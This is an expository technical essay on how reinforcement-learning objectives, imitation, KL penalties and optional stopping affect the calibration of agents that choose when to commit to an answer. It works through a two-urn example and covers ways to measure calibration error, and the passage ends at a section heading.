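Some tasks let the agent keep guessing until it is right. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. If the agent remembers its guesses, it can try the likelier jar first and then the other. An agent without memory has the same probabilities on every attempt, so it has to leave some chance of trying each jar. If it always looked in the left jar, it would never find a cookie in the right one.

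In the urn version, an agent that names A with probability q needs 1/q guesses on average when A is true and 1/(1 − q) when B is true. Its overall average is p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = √(p/(1 − p))

so the best odds of naming A are the square root of the odds that A is true. Eysenbach and Levine derive the same result for any number of options: the best probability of each option is proportional to the square root of the probability that it is right.

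At p = 0.927 the odds of A are 12.7. Their square root is 3.56, so q is 0.781, and the agent needs 1.52 guesses on average. If q equalled p, it would need exactly 2. If q were 0.99, it would need 8.2, because it would take about 100 guesses whenever B was true. An agent with memory would need 1.07.

A q of 0.781 is the best policy for a memoryless agent that can guess repeatedly, even though it looks badly underconfident here, with an ECE of 0.146. An observer who knows about the repeated guessing can recover p by squaring the odds implied by q.

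The result also depends on discounting. Reinforcement learning often multiplies each later reward or penalty by a discount factor, so mistakes count for less the later they occur. If each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, the best q is 0.781 without discounting, 0.843 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.921 with a factor of 0.8. With a factor of about 0.72 or below, the best policy is to name A every time, because the penalties for being stuck on the wrong urn come mostly later, when they are discounted. Changing the discount factor alone can therefore move q from underconfidence to saturation, with the same evidence and payoffs.

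### When q equals the posterior

In the entropy calculation, q equals p if τ is 1 and the value of each answer is the logarithm of the probability that it is right. Then e^(value/τ) is that probability, so the policy names A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p.

The teacher policy that Sin and colleagues use to score their agents has this form. The value it assigns to an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is right, plus terms that are the same for every answer. Those terms cancel in the softmax, so at τ = 1 the teacher's probabilities for the answers, given that it answers, are the exact posterior. Setting τ = 0.5 would square the odds, raising a probability of 0.927 to 0.994. Setting τ = 2 would lower it to 0.781, the same as the forgetful agent's.

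Calibration requires both the logarithm and the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, an agent that earned log p for naming A and log(1 − p) for naming B would get −0.08 for A and −2.62 for B, so it would always name A. Training an agent on the logarithm of a calibrated teacher's probabilities is therefore not enough to make the agent calibrated.

Sin and colleagues train in phases, and each phase moves the agent towards its previous policy multiplied by e^(reward/α), where α is a weight. Suppose α and τ are both 1, the two answers start equally likely, and each phase reaches its target. The odds of naming A would be 12.7 after one phase, which matches the posterior, and 161 after two, because the second phase counts the same evidence again.

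Probability matching, in which an agent chooses each option in proportion to its expected payoff, can also produce q = p. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the expected payoff of naming A is p, so a matching agent has q = p. Eysenbach and Levine list studies that found matching in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people. In one comparison, Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always chose the better option.

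Always choosing the likelier answer, as the rats do, earns more than matching. In the two-urn task, the leading urn is correct with probability p = 92.7% at a lead of 3, so an agent that always names it is right 92.7% of the time. A matching agent is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 86.5% of the time. An agent can be both calibrated and more accurate by keeping q = p in its logits and choosing greedily when it answers.

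### Imitating a demonstrator who knows the answer

An agent can also learn by training to predict what a demonstrator would do in its place. Suppose the demonstrator knows which urn is in play and always names it. Among histories in which A leads by 3, the demonstrator says "A" 92.7% of the time. The usual training loss, which Hu and colleagues used for their inference network, is lowest on average when q equals 0.927. This result holds at every lead, with no need to choose τ.

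*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea on a large scale. The researchers generated many random tasks, computed the best action in each, and trained a transformer to predict that action from a record of past actions and rewards. The network had no access to the task's hidden properties, so it had to spread its probability over the actions that could still be best. The paper shows that, under some conditions, sampling from the network is equivalent to posterior sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is best.

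In one experiment, each task had five slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. Given a fixed record of past plays, the network did about as well as Thompson sampling, a standard form of posterior sampling, and better than choosing the arm with the highest average so far. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) restates the theoretical result and adds that the past plays don't have to come from a good algorithm. Data from a poor algorithm still carries evidence, and the correct labels provide the information it lacks.

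Copying a demonstrator's stopping decisions can make an agent commit too early. A demonstrator who already knows the urn has no reason to pay for a draw and names it immediately. The agent learns to do the same, but it has seen no draws, so its q is 0.5 and it is right half the time. Its ECE is zero, but its average earnings are zero too, compared with 0.534 for the best agent. To avoid this, a designer can use the demonstrator's answers as labels and let another method decide when to stop, much as Lee and colleagues separate data collection from the labels.

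A demonstrator who knows more than the agent but can still be wrong causes a different problem. Suppose the demonstrator sees one extra ball before the episode, which the agent doesn't see, and then follows the best stopping rule, counting that ball. If the extra ball is red, the demonstrator stops when the visible lead for A is only 2 and says "A". The agent therefore sees the demonstrator sometimes stop at a lead of 2, and never say "B" when it does.

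The agent learns to answer at a lead of 2 some of the time, with q = 1. The demonstrator's answers there are right 92.7% of the time because of the extra ball, but the agent doesn't have that ball and is right only 84.5% of the time. It has copied the demonstrator's confidence without the information that justified it, and the demonstrations would not reveal the problem. In general, imitation makes q the probability that the demonstrator would say "A" when answering at that point. This equals p if the demonstrator always knows the truth and the decision to stop depends only on evidence that the agent can also see.

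### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers often start from a reference policy that already works, such as a language model trained on text, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight that again serves as τ. Schulman and colleagues show that the best policy then gives each action its reference probability multiplied by e^(value/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference policy gives all actions equal probability, the penalty acts like an entropy bonus.

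For the two commit actions, the new logit difference is the reference policy's difference plus (2p − 1)(R + L)/τ. If the reference policy is calibrated, its logit difference at a lead of 3 is 2.54. With τ = 1, the reward adds 1.71, so q rises from 0.927 to 0.986. The evidence counts twice, through the reference policy and through the reward. A stronger penalty reduces the effect, but q still rises to 0.938 with τ = 10. Any reward for correct answers pushes a calibrated reference policy towards overconfidence.

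In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) asks when an update of this kind exactly matches Bayes' rule. A reward and a KL penalty modify a baseline distribution over the options, and Ortega assumes that the result is the true conditional distribution in a single probability model that also contains the baseline and the evidence. The reward signal for each option, divided by τ, must then equal the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies that option's probability. The signal includes any value the agent expects afterwards, which is zero here because an answer ends the episode.

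In the two-urn task, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.927, and the probability of B falls from 0.5 to 0.073. At τ = 1 the signal should therefore be log(0.927/0.5) = 0.62 for A and log(0.073/0.5) = −1.92 for B, but the actual average payoffs are 0.85 and −0.85. Ortega shows that a posterior determines rewards only up to an additive constant, and adding the same constant to both signals would not change the policy. However, the difference between the signals affects the policy, and that difference is 1.71 instead of the required 2.54.

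Changing τ can correct that difference at one lead but not at every lead. Each extra step in A's favour adds 0.85 to the log odds, but the four steps from a lead of 0 to a lead of 4 add 0.80, 0.58, 0.33 and 0.16 to the difference in payoffs. No fixed reward for right and wrong answers can match Bayes' rule at all leads, because the log odds keep growing with the lead while the difference in payoffs approaches a limit.

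For models that use the same values in several updates, Ortega also requires that the value of a state of knowledge depend only on what is known, not on the order in which the facts arrived. This condition links the rewards for learning about one variable from another to the rewards for learning in the opposite direction. Ortega treats both conditions as strong assumptions and notes that many KL-penalised methods produce updates that resemble posteriors but are not. Multiplying a starting probability by an exponential therefore does not by itself make a policy trained with a KL penalty Bayesian.

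### Working back from q to p

Suppose an observer sees a commit probability of 0.847 and wants to know how strong the agent's evidence was. The answer depends on how the agent was trained:

| Assumed training objective | Implied p when q = 0.847 |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a demonstrator who always knows the answer | 0.847 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 1, payoffs of +1 and −1 | 0.927 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1, payoffs of +1 and −1 | 0.543 |
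| Entropy bonus, τ = 1, wrongly naming A costs 9 | 0.976 |
| Repeated guessing without memory or discounting | 0.968 |
| KL penalty, τ = 1, calibrated reference policy | 0.707 |
| Reward alone, training unfinished | Any value above 0.5 |

The same q can result from evidence that barely favours A or from evidence that makes A about forty times as likely as B. An observer can recover p only if training has come close to its end point and they know the objective, the payoffs, the effective temperature and any reference policy. Without that information, q shows how strongly the policy prefers one answer to the other, and the observer has to check the agent's record of right and wrong answers to see whether that preference is a reliable probability.

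## Measuring the calibration error at commitment

After many episodes, an evaluator has a record of how confident the agent was in each answer and whether the answer was right. The evaluator then sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin.

### Calculating the error by hand

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

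ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

Suppose an agent commits 1,000 times, at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 0.74 | +0.06 | 0.012 |
| 0.97 | 700 | 0.90 | +0.07 | 0.049 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.063. More than three quarters of it comes from the answers at 0.97, because there are so many of them.

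A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first point is just above the diagonal and the other two are below it, where confidence exceeds accuracy.

The ECE ignores the direction of each gap. Keeping the signs gives an average of +0.059, which equals the agent's overall confidence (0.899) minus its overall accuracy (0.840), so the agent is overconfident on the whole. The signed average could be zero for an agent that is badly overconfident in one bin and badly underconfident in another, so both it and the ECE are worth reporting.

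Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also report a Positive Calibration Error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It is 0.061 in the example. They point out that the ECE can fall during reinforcement learning just because accuracy improves. The Positive Calibration Error has the same problem. If an agent's confidence is always 0.99 and its accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90, both measures fall from 0.19 to 0.09, although its confidence still doesn't respond to the evidence. Reports of either measure should therefore include accuracy.

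### The probability of A and the confidence in the answer

An evaluator can compare q, the probability of A, with whether A is true, or compare the agent's confidence in its chosen answer with whether that answer was right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines the ECE for yes-or-no questions in the first way. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes the standard ECE as a measure of confidence in the top answer, and treats calibration for each possible answer as a separate quantity.

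The two can differ. Suppose an agent learned the two-urn task with a fair coin and became perfectly calibrated. It stops at a lead of 3, with q = 0.927 when A leads and q = 0.073 when B leads. An evaluator then tests it on episodes in which urn A is in play only one time in five. The two urns mirror each other, so the agent still names the right urn 92.7% of the time, whichever one it faces. Its confidence is always 0.927, which matches its accuracy, so the ECE for confidence is zero.

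The agent's "A" answers are right only 76% of the time, while its "B" answers are right 98% of the time. When the agent names A, q is 0.167 higher than the true frequency of A, and when it names B, q is still 0.054 too high. The ECE for q is 0.081. The agent gives A too much probability everywhere, and an evaluator who looked only at confidence would miss this bias.

If the bins match, a greedy agent's ECE for confidence is at most its ECE for q, because sorting by confidence pools the "A" and "B" answers, so their errors can cancel.

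The two measurements are also easy to mix up. The formula in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) compares the probability of the positive class with the accuracy of the predicted class. If a calibrated classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.1, it predicts the negative class and is right 90% of the time, so this formula would produce a gap of 0.8.

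For agents that sample their answers, *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) defines the ECE with the probability of the sampled answer as the confidence, even if another answer was more probable. Using the larger of q and 1 − q instead would give a perfectly calibrated sampling agent with q = p = 0.927 an ECE of 0.062, because the agent is right only 86.5% of the time.

### One data point per episode

An agent may have a value of q at every step, but it commits only once, so each episode should contribute one data point. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that produce a confidence throughout an episode, although success is known only at the end. Pooling every step would count an episode with 20 draws 20 times, even though it has only one outcome. Long episodes, which are the ones with conflicting evidence, would therefore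 dominate the result.

The evaluator then has to choose the bins. Equal-width bins split the range from 0 to 1 equally. When a greedy agent chooses between two answers, its confidence is never below 0.5, so half of these bins stay empty. If its confidence is usually close to 1, nearly all its answers fall into the top bin, which groups 0.91 with 0.999. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins, but they can't separate answers that have exactly the same confidence. Answers often cluster at one confidence level because the stopping rule tends to end episodes at similar strengths of evidence.

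Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it. In the example with 1,000 answers, merging the bins at 0.60 and 0.80 lets their opposite gaps partly cancel and lowers the ECE from 0.063 to 0.059. Using more bins reveals more of these gaps but leaves fewer answers in each bin. In tests on synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that the ECE with equal-width bins varied by up to 0.02 as the number of bins went from 5 to 50, while the ECE with equal-count bins stayed stable.

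### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated agent has a measured ECE above zero. Suppose such an agent commits 300 times with confidence close to 0.9, and an evaluator sorts the answers into ten equal bins of 30. On average, 27 answers in each bin are right, but chance variation gives a bin's accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or 0.055. If a bell curve approximates this variation, the average distance from 0.9 is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.044 (the exact average distance is 0.042). The ECE is calculated from the size of each gap, regardless of direction, so these chance errors do not cancel, and the evaluator will measure an ECE of about 0.044 on average.

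For M equal bins, N commitments and accuracy a, the noise floor is roughly

0.8 × √(M × a(1 − a)/N)

Using a single bin would reduce the floor to 0.014 in this example, and so would collecting 3,000 commitments instead of 300. Halving the floor takes four times as many episodes.

When the bins are unequal, an evaluator can find the floor by simulation. The evaluator keeps the recorded confidences, randomly marks each answer right with probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the distribution of ECEs expected from a perfectly calibrated agent. For the 300 commitments above, about one simulation in twenty would give an ECE over 0.06, so a measured value of 0.05 would not be evidence of miscalibration. For the earlier agent with 1,000 answers, the average simulated ECE would be about 0.012, far below the measured 0.063.

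Another option is to subtract an estimate of the noise. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the ordinary estimate reject well-calibrated models too often and recommends a corrected estimate. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative when the true error is small.

### Intervals for the error

An evaluator can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result depends on the particular episodes in the record. The evaluator draws episodes from the record at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many episodes as the record, and then recalculates the result. After this is repeated perhaps 1,000 times, the middle 95% of the results form an interval.

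The evaluator should resample whole independent units. Okcu and colleagues resampled whole trajectories in their grid experiment because the decisions came from only 95 of them. The evaluator should likewise keep together episodes that start from the same puzzle or prompt. An interval from one trained agent does not show how much calibration would vary if its developers trained it again from a different random start.

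Bootstrapping inflates the ECE because resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the record. In the example with 300 commitments, the true ECE is zero and the measured value averages 0.044, but the resampled values would average about 0.062. An interval built from them would exclude the true value. The simulation with random outcomes is a better test of whether an agent is calibrated, while the bootstrap is better suited to the signed gap or the accuracy in one bin.

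Results from a robotics paper show why the intervals matter. *EGT* (2026) predicts the probability that a planned path will be carried out successfully, and compares 650 predictions with one simulated run each:

| Predicted probability | Runs | Average prediction | Success rate | 95% interval for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 61 | 0.066 | 0.213 | 0.129 to 0.331 |
| 0.80 to 0.96 | 40 | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.912 to 1.000 |
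| 0.96 to just below 1 | 64 | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.943 to 1.000 |
| Exactly 1 | 485 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.979 to 0.997 |

The four gaps give an ECE of 0.028, and about half of it comes from the 61 runs in the lowest bin, which is clearly underconfident. In the two middle bins the average prediction lies inside the interval, so the apparent underconfidence could be luck. Predictions of exactly 1 are slightly overconfident, since four of those runs failed. Equal-count bins have the weakness that they can split identical predictions. Ten bins of 65 would spread the 485 predictions of exactly 1 over at least seven bins.

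### Estimates without bins

Very narrow bins and very many episodes would not always solve the problem. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and 49.99% on the rest. It never rains on the first group of days and always rains on the second. The exact ECE is about 0.50, but it would be zero if the forecaster predicted 50% every day. Any bin wide enough to contain both forecasts would also give an error of nearly zero.

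Whether that error is large depends on how people use the forecast. The predictions are within 0.01 percentage points of being calibrated, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% would be wrong every day. The same could happen to a reviewer who accepts an agent's answers when their confidence is above a fixed threshold, if most of the answers have a confidence close to it.

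Because of such cases, no method can estimate the ECE reliably for every possible agent. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that this remains true with infinite data, even if accuracy is a continuous function of confidence. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports the same problem for the version of the ECE that squares each gap. An evaluator therefore has to either assume something about how accuracy varies with confidence or settle for a bound.

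Ciosek and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the calibration error, which is useful for certifying that the error is small. The bound assumes a limit on how much accuracy rises and falls in total as confidence increases. That total is at most 1 if accuracy never falls as confidence rises, a condition they consider reasonable for trained classifiers. A partly trained policy may violate this condition because q lags in rarely visited states, so the agent could be less confident after a rare history with strong evidence than after a common one with weak evidence. Their other method avoids the assumption by adding a small amount of random noise to each probability, which forces accuracy to vary smoothly with the resulting probability.

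Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a lower bound in *V-ECE*. They split the data into parts, use all but one part to fit a function that corrects the probabilities, and test the correction on the remaining part. For the ordinary ECE, only the direction of the correction matters. When the function lowers a confidence of 0.97, the answer contributes 0.97 to the estimate if it was wrong and −0.03 if it was right. When the function raises a confidence of 0.60, the answer contributes 0.40 if right and −0.60 if wrong. The estimate is the average contribution.

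In the example with 1,000 answers, the correct directions give 0.063, the same as the ECE. If the function wrongly lowered the 0.60 answers, their contribution would change from 0.002 to −0.002 and the estimate would fall to 0.059. A wrong direction can only reduce the expected estimate, so the method doesn't overestimate the error on average. For a perfectly calibrated agent, the expected estimate is zero because directions learned from some episodes are independent of chance variation in the others.

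On tasks where Berta and colleagues knew the true error, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for questions with two answers. They also proved that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting. Binning overestimates the error on average and this method underestimates it, so reporting both estimates would give a reader a sense of the range.

Kernel methods replace bins with a weighted average over nearby probabilities. This avoids sharp boundaries between bins, but the evaluator has to choose how wide a range to average over. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) reports that the results are highly sensitive to this choice. A related measure, the smooth calibration error, changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly, and is about 0.01% for the rain forecaster. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration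 error* (2025) shows that a small smooth error also guarantees a small ECE if accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, which it does not in the rain forecasts.

### The Brier score, log loss and discrimination

A low ECE does not make an agent's probabilities useful. If the agent with 1,000 answers gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy of 0.84, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help a reviewer find the doubtful answers. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about agents that predict what their environment will do next. A good forecast should be sharp as well as calibrated, with probabilities close to 0 or 1 where the evidence allows.

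The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The score is proper, which means an agent gets the best expected score by giving its true probability of being right.

For answers grouped by exact confidence, the Brier score splits into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

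The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps, 0.0042 in the example. The discrimination term is the weighted average of the squared differences between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, 0.0094 here. The base uncertainty is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344, which is the score of an agent that always gives 0.84. The total is 0.0042 − 0.0094 + 0.1344 = 0.129. The overconfident agent beats the calibrated but uninformative one because its accuracy is higher when its confidence is higher. Correcting its probabilities without changing their order would remove the calibration term and lower its score to 0.125.

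The Brier score is the same whether an evaluator uses q or the confidence in the chosen answer, but its split into terms can differ. For the agent tested with urn A in play one time in five, the score is 0.068 either way. The calibration term is zero when computed from confidence but 0.009 when computed from q, because only the calculation with q detects the agent's bias towards A.

Log loss, also a proper score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the true answer. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. The next table changes only the confidence of the 700 most confident answers, which are right 90% of the time:

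| Confidence of the 700 answers | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.014 | 0.126 | 0.411 | 0.665 |
| 0.97 | 0.063 | 0.129 | 0.448 | 0.665 |
| 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.667 | 0.665 |

Raising the implied probability from 0.97 to 0.999 barely affects the Brier score but raises the log loss by about half. A single mistake at a probability of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite, as would happen with the four failed runs in *EGT*. Rounding can cause this for a saturated policy, since a computer may store a probability extremely close to 1 as exactly 1. Calculating the log loss directly from the difference between the commit logits avoids this.

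The last column is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't change in the table because the order of the confidences stays the same. A good score on either AUROC or ECE is therefore no evidence of a good score on the other.

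### When the simulator knows p

An ordinary record contains only right and wrong answers. If a simulator can calculate the exact posterior p, the evaluator can compare q with p at every commitment, which removes the noise floor. In the two-urn task, a perfectly calibrated agent that uses all its evidence has q − p = 0 in every episode, whatever the outcomes. For a saturated agent that stops at a lead of 3, one episode is enough to find the gap of 0.073.

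The comparison also separates the agent's errors from bad luck. On average,

Brier score = average of (q − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

The last term is the uncertainty that no agent could remove with the same evidence. At a lead of 3 it is 0.068, so an agent that scores 0.068 there has made the best possible use of the evidence.

Checking an agent's confidence against the exact posterior p can also reveal that the agent has lost information. Suppose it stops at a lead of 2 in half its episodes and at a lead of 4 in the other half, but its network represents both leads identically and its confidence is always 0.906. This matches its average accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the exact posteriors are 0.845 and 0.967, so each confidence is off by 0.061. An evaluator who knew only whether each answer was right would find perfect calibration and no discrimination, but could not tell whether the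 agent had discarded evidence or the evidence was equally strong in every episode.

Sin and colleagues use the exact posterior to separate lucky guesses from answers backed by enough evidence, since outcomes alone don't distinguish the two. They found that only 66 to 92% of the answers given with sufficient evidence were correct, depending on the training method. The evidence for those answers supported one option with a probability of at least 0.95, so many of the mistakes must have come from the agents misreading it.

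The simulator must use the right starting probabilities. In the test with urn A in play one time in five, a simulator still set for a fair coin would calculate p = 0.927 whenever A led by 3. The agent's q would equal this p, so the evaluator would again miss the bias towards A. The evaluator can easily check the simulator by comparing p with the outcomes.

### Three misleading results

The ECE can be large because the evaluator compared the wrong quantities. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, Paul (2026) trained controllers to choose how to set up a language model for each task from 729 combinations of options, such as the prompt style and the number of verification steps. Paul took the softmax probability of the chosen combination as the controller's confidence and compared it with whether the language model completed the task. The ECE was 0.607 over four runs of 60 episodes.

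The average confidence was 0.0014, while the two kinds of controller had success rates of 0.64 and 0.58. The confidence is almost exactly 1/729, the value a softmax gives when all the combinations have similar scores. As Paul explains, the success rate depends on the task and the language model, not on the number of combinations. With only two equally good combinations, the average confidence would have been 0.5 and the ECE about 0.11, but the confidence would have been no more informative about the controller's chances of success. A commit probability avoids this problem because each of its two options is a claim about the world that can be true or false. The raw probability of naming A has the same problem as the controller's confidence.

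A pooled ECE can also be misleadingly low. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model trained with reinforcement learning to give calibrated probabilities. They asked it whether other models' responses contained failures such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its ECE was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median within individual benchmarks was 0.168, compared with 0.074 for a perfectly calibrated model on the same data. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's error was higher than 95% of the values expected from a calibrated model.

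Jev ranked responses within a benchmark well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but its average probability differed from the benchmark's actual share of failures by a median of 0.125. Some benchmarks had more failures than its probabilities implied and others had fewer, so these errors cancelled in the pooled results. The same thing happens if an agent has a confidence of 0.7 on two equally common kinds of puzzle and is right 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other. Its pooled ECE is zero, but its probabilities are wrong by 0.2 on both kinds. Someone who uses the agent on only one kind needs the calibration error for that kind.

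Pooling can distort discrimination too. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) studied DiffusionGemma, a language model that fills in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. They measured its confidence by how concentrated its probabilities were when it committed to each token. On mathematics problems the AUROC was 0.749 (95% interval 0.602 to 0.879), so confidence helped identify right answers. On factual questions it was 0.471 (0.383 to 0.544), which is not distinguishable from chance. Pooling the types of task gave 0.437, lower than either figure, which makes it look as if the model was wrong more often when it was more confident.

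Asaria and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. The model's typical confidence differed between the task types, as did its accuracy, which was 76% on the mathematics problems and 91% on the factual questions. If it were more confident in every mathematics answer than in any factual one, each wrong mathematics answer would outrank every right factual answer, and the combined AUROC would be 0.44 even with the discrimination within each set unchanged. An AUROC below 0.5 would indicate poor ranking, but would not by itself show how far the probabilities were from the truth.

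### Expected Agent Calibration Error

The name of the Expected Agent Calibration Error suggests that it might already measure calibration error at commitment. *Calibration Enhanced Decision Maker* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces this measure for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. The paper applies it to networks that treat decision-making as sequence prediction, such as Decision Transformer, and proves that the measure is related to a distance between state-action marginal distributions, which describe how often each combination of situation and action occurs.

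An agent's state-action distribution describes its behaviour as a whole, while the ECE at commitment measures how closely a probability matches the frequency of right answers. The two greedy two-urn agents from earlier, with confidences of 0.51 and 0.99, visit the same states and take the same actions, so the distance between their state-action distributions is zero, but their ECEs are very different.

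## How the choice of when to stop affects calibration

An agent that decides when to answer chooses moments when its evidence looks strong, whereas a classifier is tested on cases someone else picks. The exact posterior, p, stays calibrated despite this selection, under any stopping rule that uses only the agent's history. But an agent with a less accurate belief can become overconfident just by choosing when to answer.

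### Why the exact posterior stays calibrated

Suppose an agent in the two-urn task draws a particular sequence of balls, h. Let s(h) be the probability that, given those balls, the policy keeps drawing until h is complete and then stops. The policy sees only the balls, so s(h) is the same for both urns. The proof takes four steps:

1. If urn A is in play, the probability of drawing h and stopping there is P(h | A) × s(h).
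2. If urn B is in play, it is P(h | B) × s(h).
3. In the ratio of the two, s(h) cancels. The likelihood ratio is the same as if someone had fixed the number of draws in advance, and so is p.
4. Now collect every history at which the agent stops with the same posterior, say 0.8. A is true in 80% of the episodes with each of these histories, so it is true in 80% of the whole group.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) prove both halves of this argument in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* and extend them to more general kinds of data. They note that the argument also covers rules that stop with some probability, as a sampling policy does.

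The result holds even for a rule that seems rigged. Suppose the agent stops as soon as red is ahead, and otherwise gives up after three draws:

| Lead for A at the end | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Share of these episodes in which A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.847 | 0.363 | 0.700 |
| −1 | 0.126 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| −3 | 0.027 | 0.343 | 0.073 |

The last column matches the exact posterior at each lead. The rule does produce misleading results more often. When urn B is in play, red ends up ahead in 36.3% of episodes, compared with 21.6% if the agent always drew three balls. But under the rule, red's lead in these episodes is only one ball, and p is at most 0.70 for a lead of that size.

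There is also a limit to how often an agent can mislead itself by drawing until the evidence favors a chosen answer. Hendriksen and colleagues show that if B is true and the two answers were equally likely at the start, the probability that the odds of A ever reach a value c is at most 1/c. The odds at a lead of 3 are 12.7, so an agent that stopped only when A led by 3 would stop in at most 7.9% of the episodes with urn B and draw forever in the rest.

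The proof requires that the decision to stop depend on nothing related to the urn except the agent's history. The demonstrator who had seen an extra ball broke this condition. Logging errors can break it too, if the log includes something the agent saw only after answering. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026), which studies controllers that must stay safe while they learn, ends the record at the committing action because the next observation comes too late to justify that action. An evaluator should compute p from a record that ends at the same point.

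The proof also requires the starting probabilities and the signal probabilities to be correct. This requirement is central to a long argument among statisticians.

### The dispute over optional stopping

Optional stopping, which means looking at the data so far to decide whether to collect more, is a known problem for ordinary significance tests. In one simulation in *Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014), a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had a real rate of 11.5% when sampling stopped at the first significant result or after 25 observations. Other psychologists had argued that optional stopping is also a problem for Bayesian analyses because it distorts the distribution of their results.

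Rouder replied that the thing to check is whether the posterior odds match how often each hypothesis is true, not how the odds are distributed. He simulated experiments in which the true effect was either zero or 0.4 standard deviations, and stopped each one when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 in favor of either hypothesis or after 25 observations. About 58% of the experiments reached 10 to 1. The results clustered at that value, but among experiments with the same posterior odds, the two hypotheses were true in the proportions that the odds implied.

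De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, objected that these simulations drew their data from the same prior that the analysis assumed. Their own simulations used a standard test whose prior spreads the effect over a wide range of sizes, but generated the data with one fixed, moderate effect. With ten observations, the posterior odds were slightly off. When sampling could stop early once the posterior odds reached 10 to 1, they were on average well above the true odds.

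In a variant of the two-urn task, half the episodes use the usual urns. In the other half, both urns hold equal numbers of red and blue balls, so the draws reveal nothing. The agent knows about the mixture but not which kind of episode it is in, and its exact posterior is calibrated over the mixture. On the uninformative urns alone, however, it can be right only half the time. Its average confidence there is about 0.66 if it always draws nine balls, and about 0.70 if it stops at a lead of 3, which also takes nine draws on average. Stopping at a lead makes the overconfidence worse because the agent keeps drawing until chance produces a lead, which it treats as evidence under its prior.

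The two sides agree on the mathematics. Rouder accepts that posterior odds carry no useful information if both models are badly wrong, and de Heide and Grünwald accept that the odds stay calibrated if the data come from the prior. They disagree about how often researchers can assume that the data do. For an agent in a simulator, the prior is the simulator's mix of tasks, so Rouder's condition holds if the simulator is set up correctly. Once the agent meets a different mix, de Heide and Grünwald's objection applies, and the agent's calibration can suffer more if it chooses when to answer.

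### When a noisy belief triggers the answer

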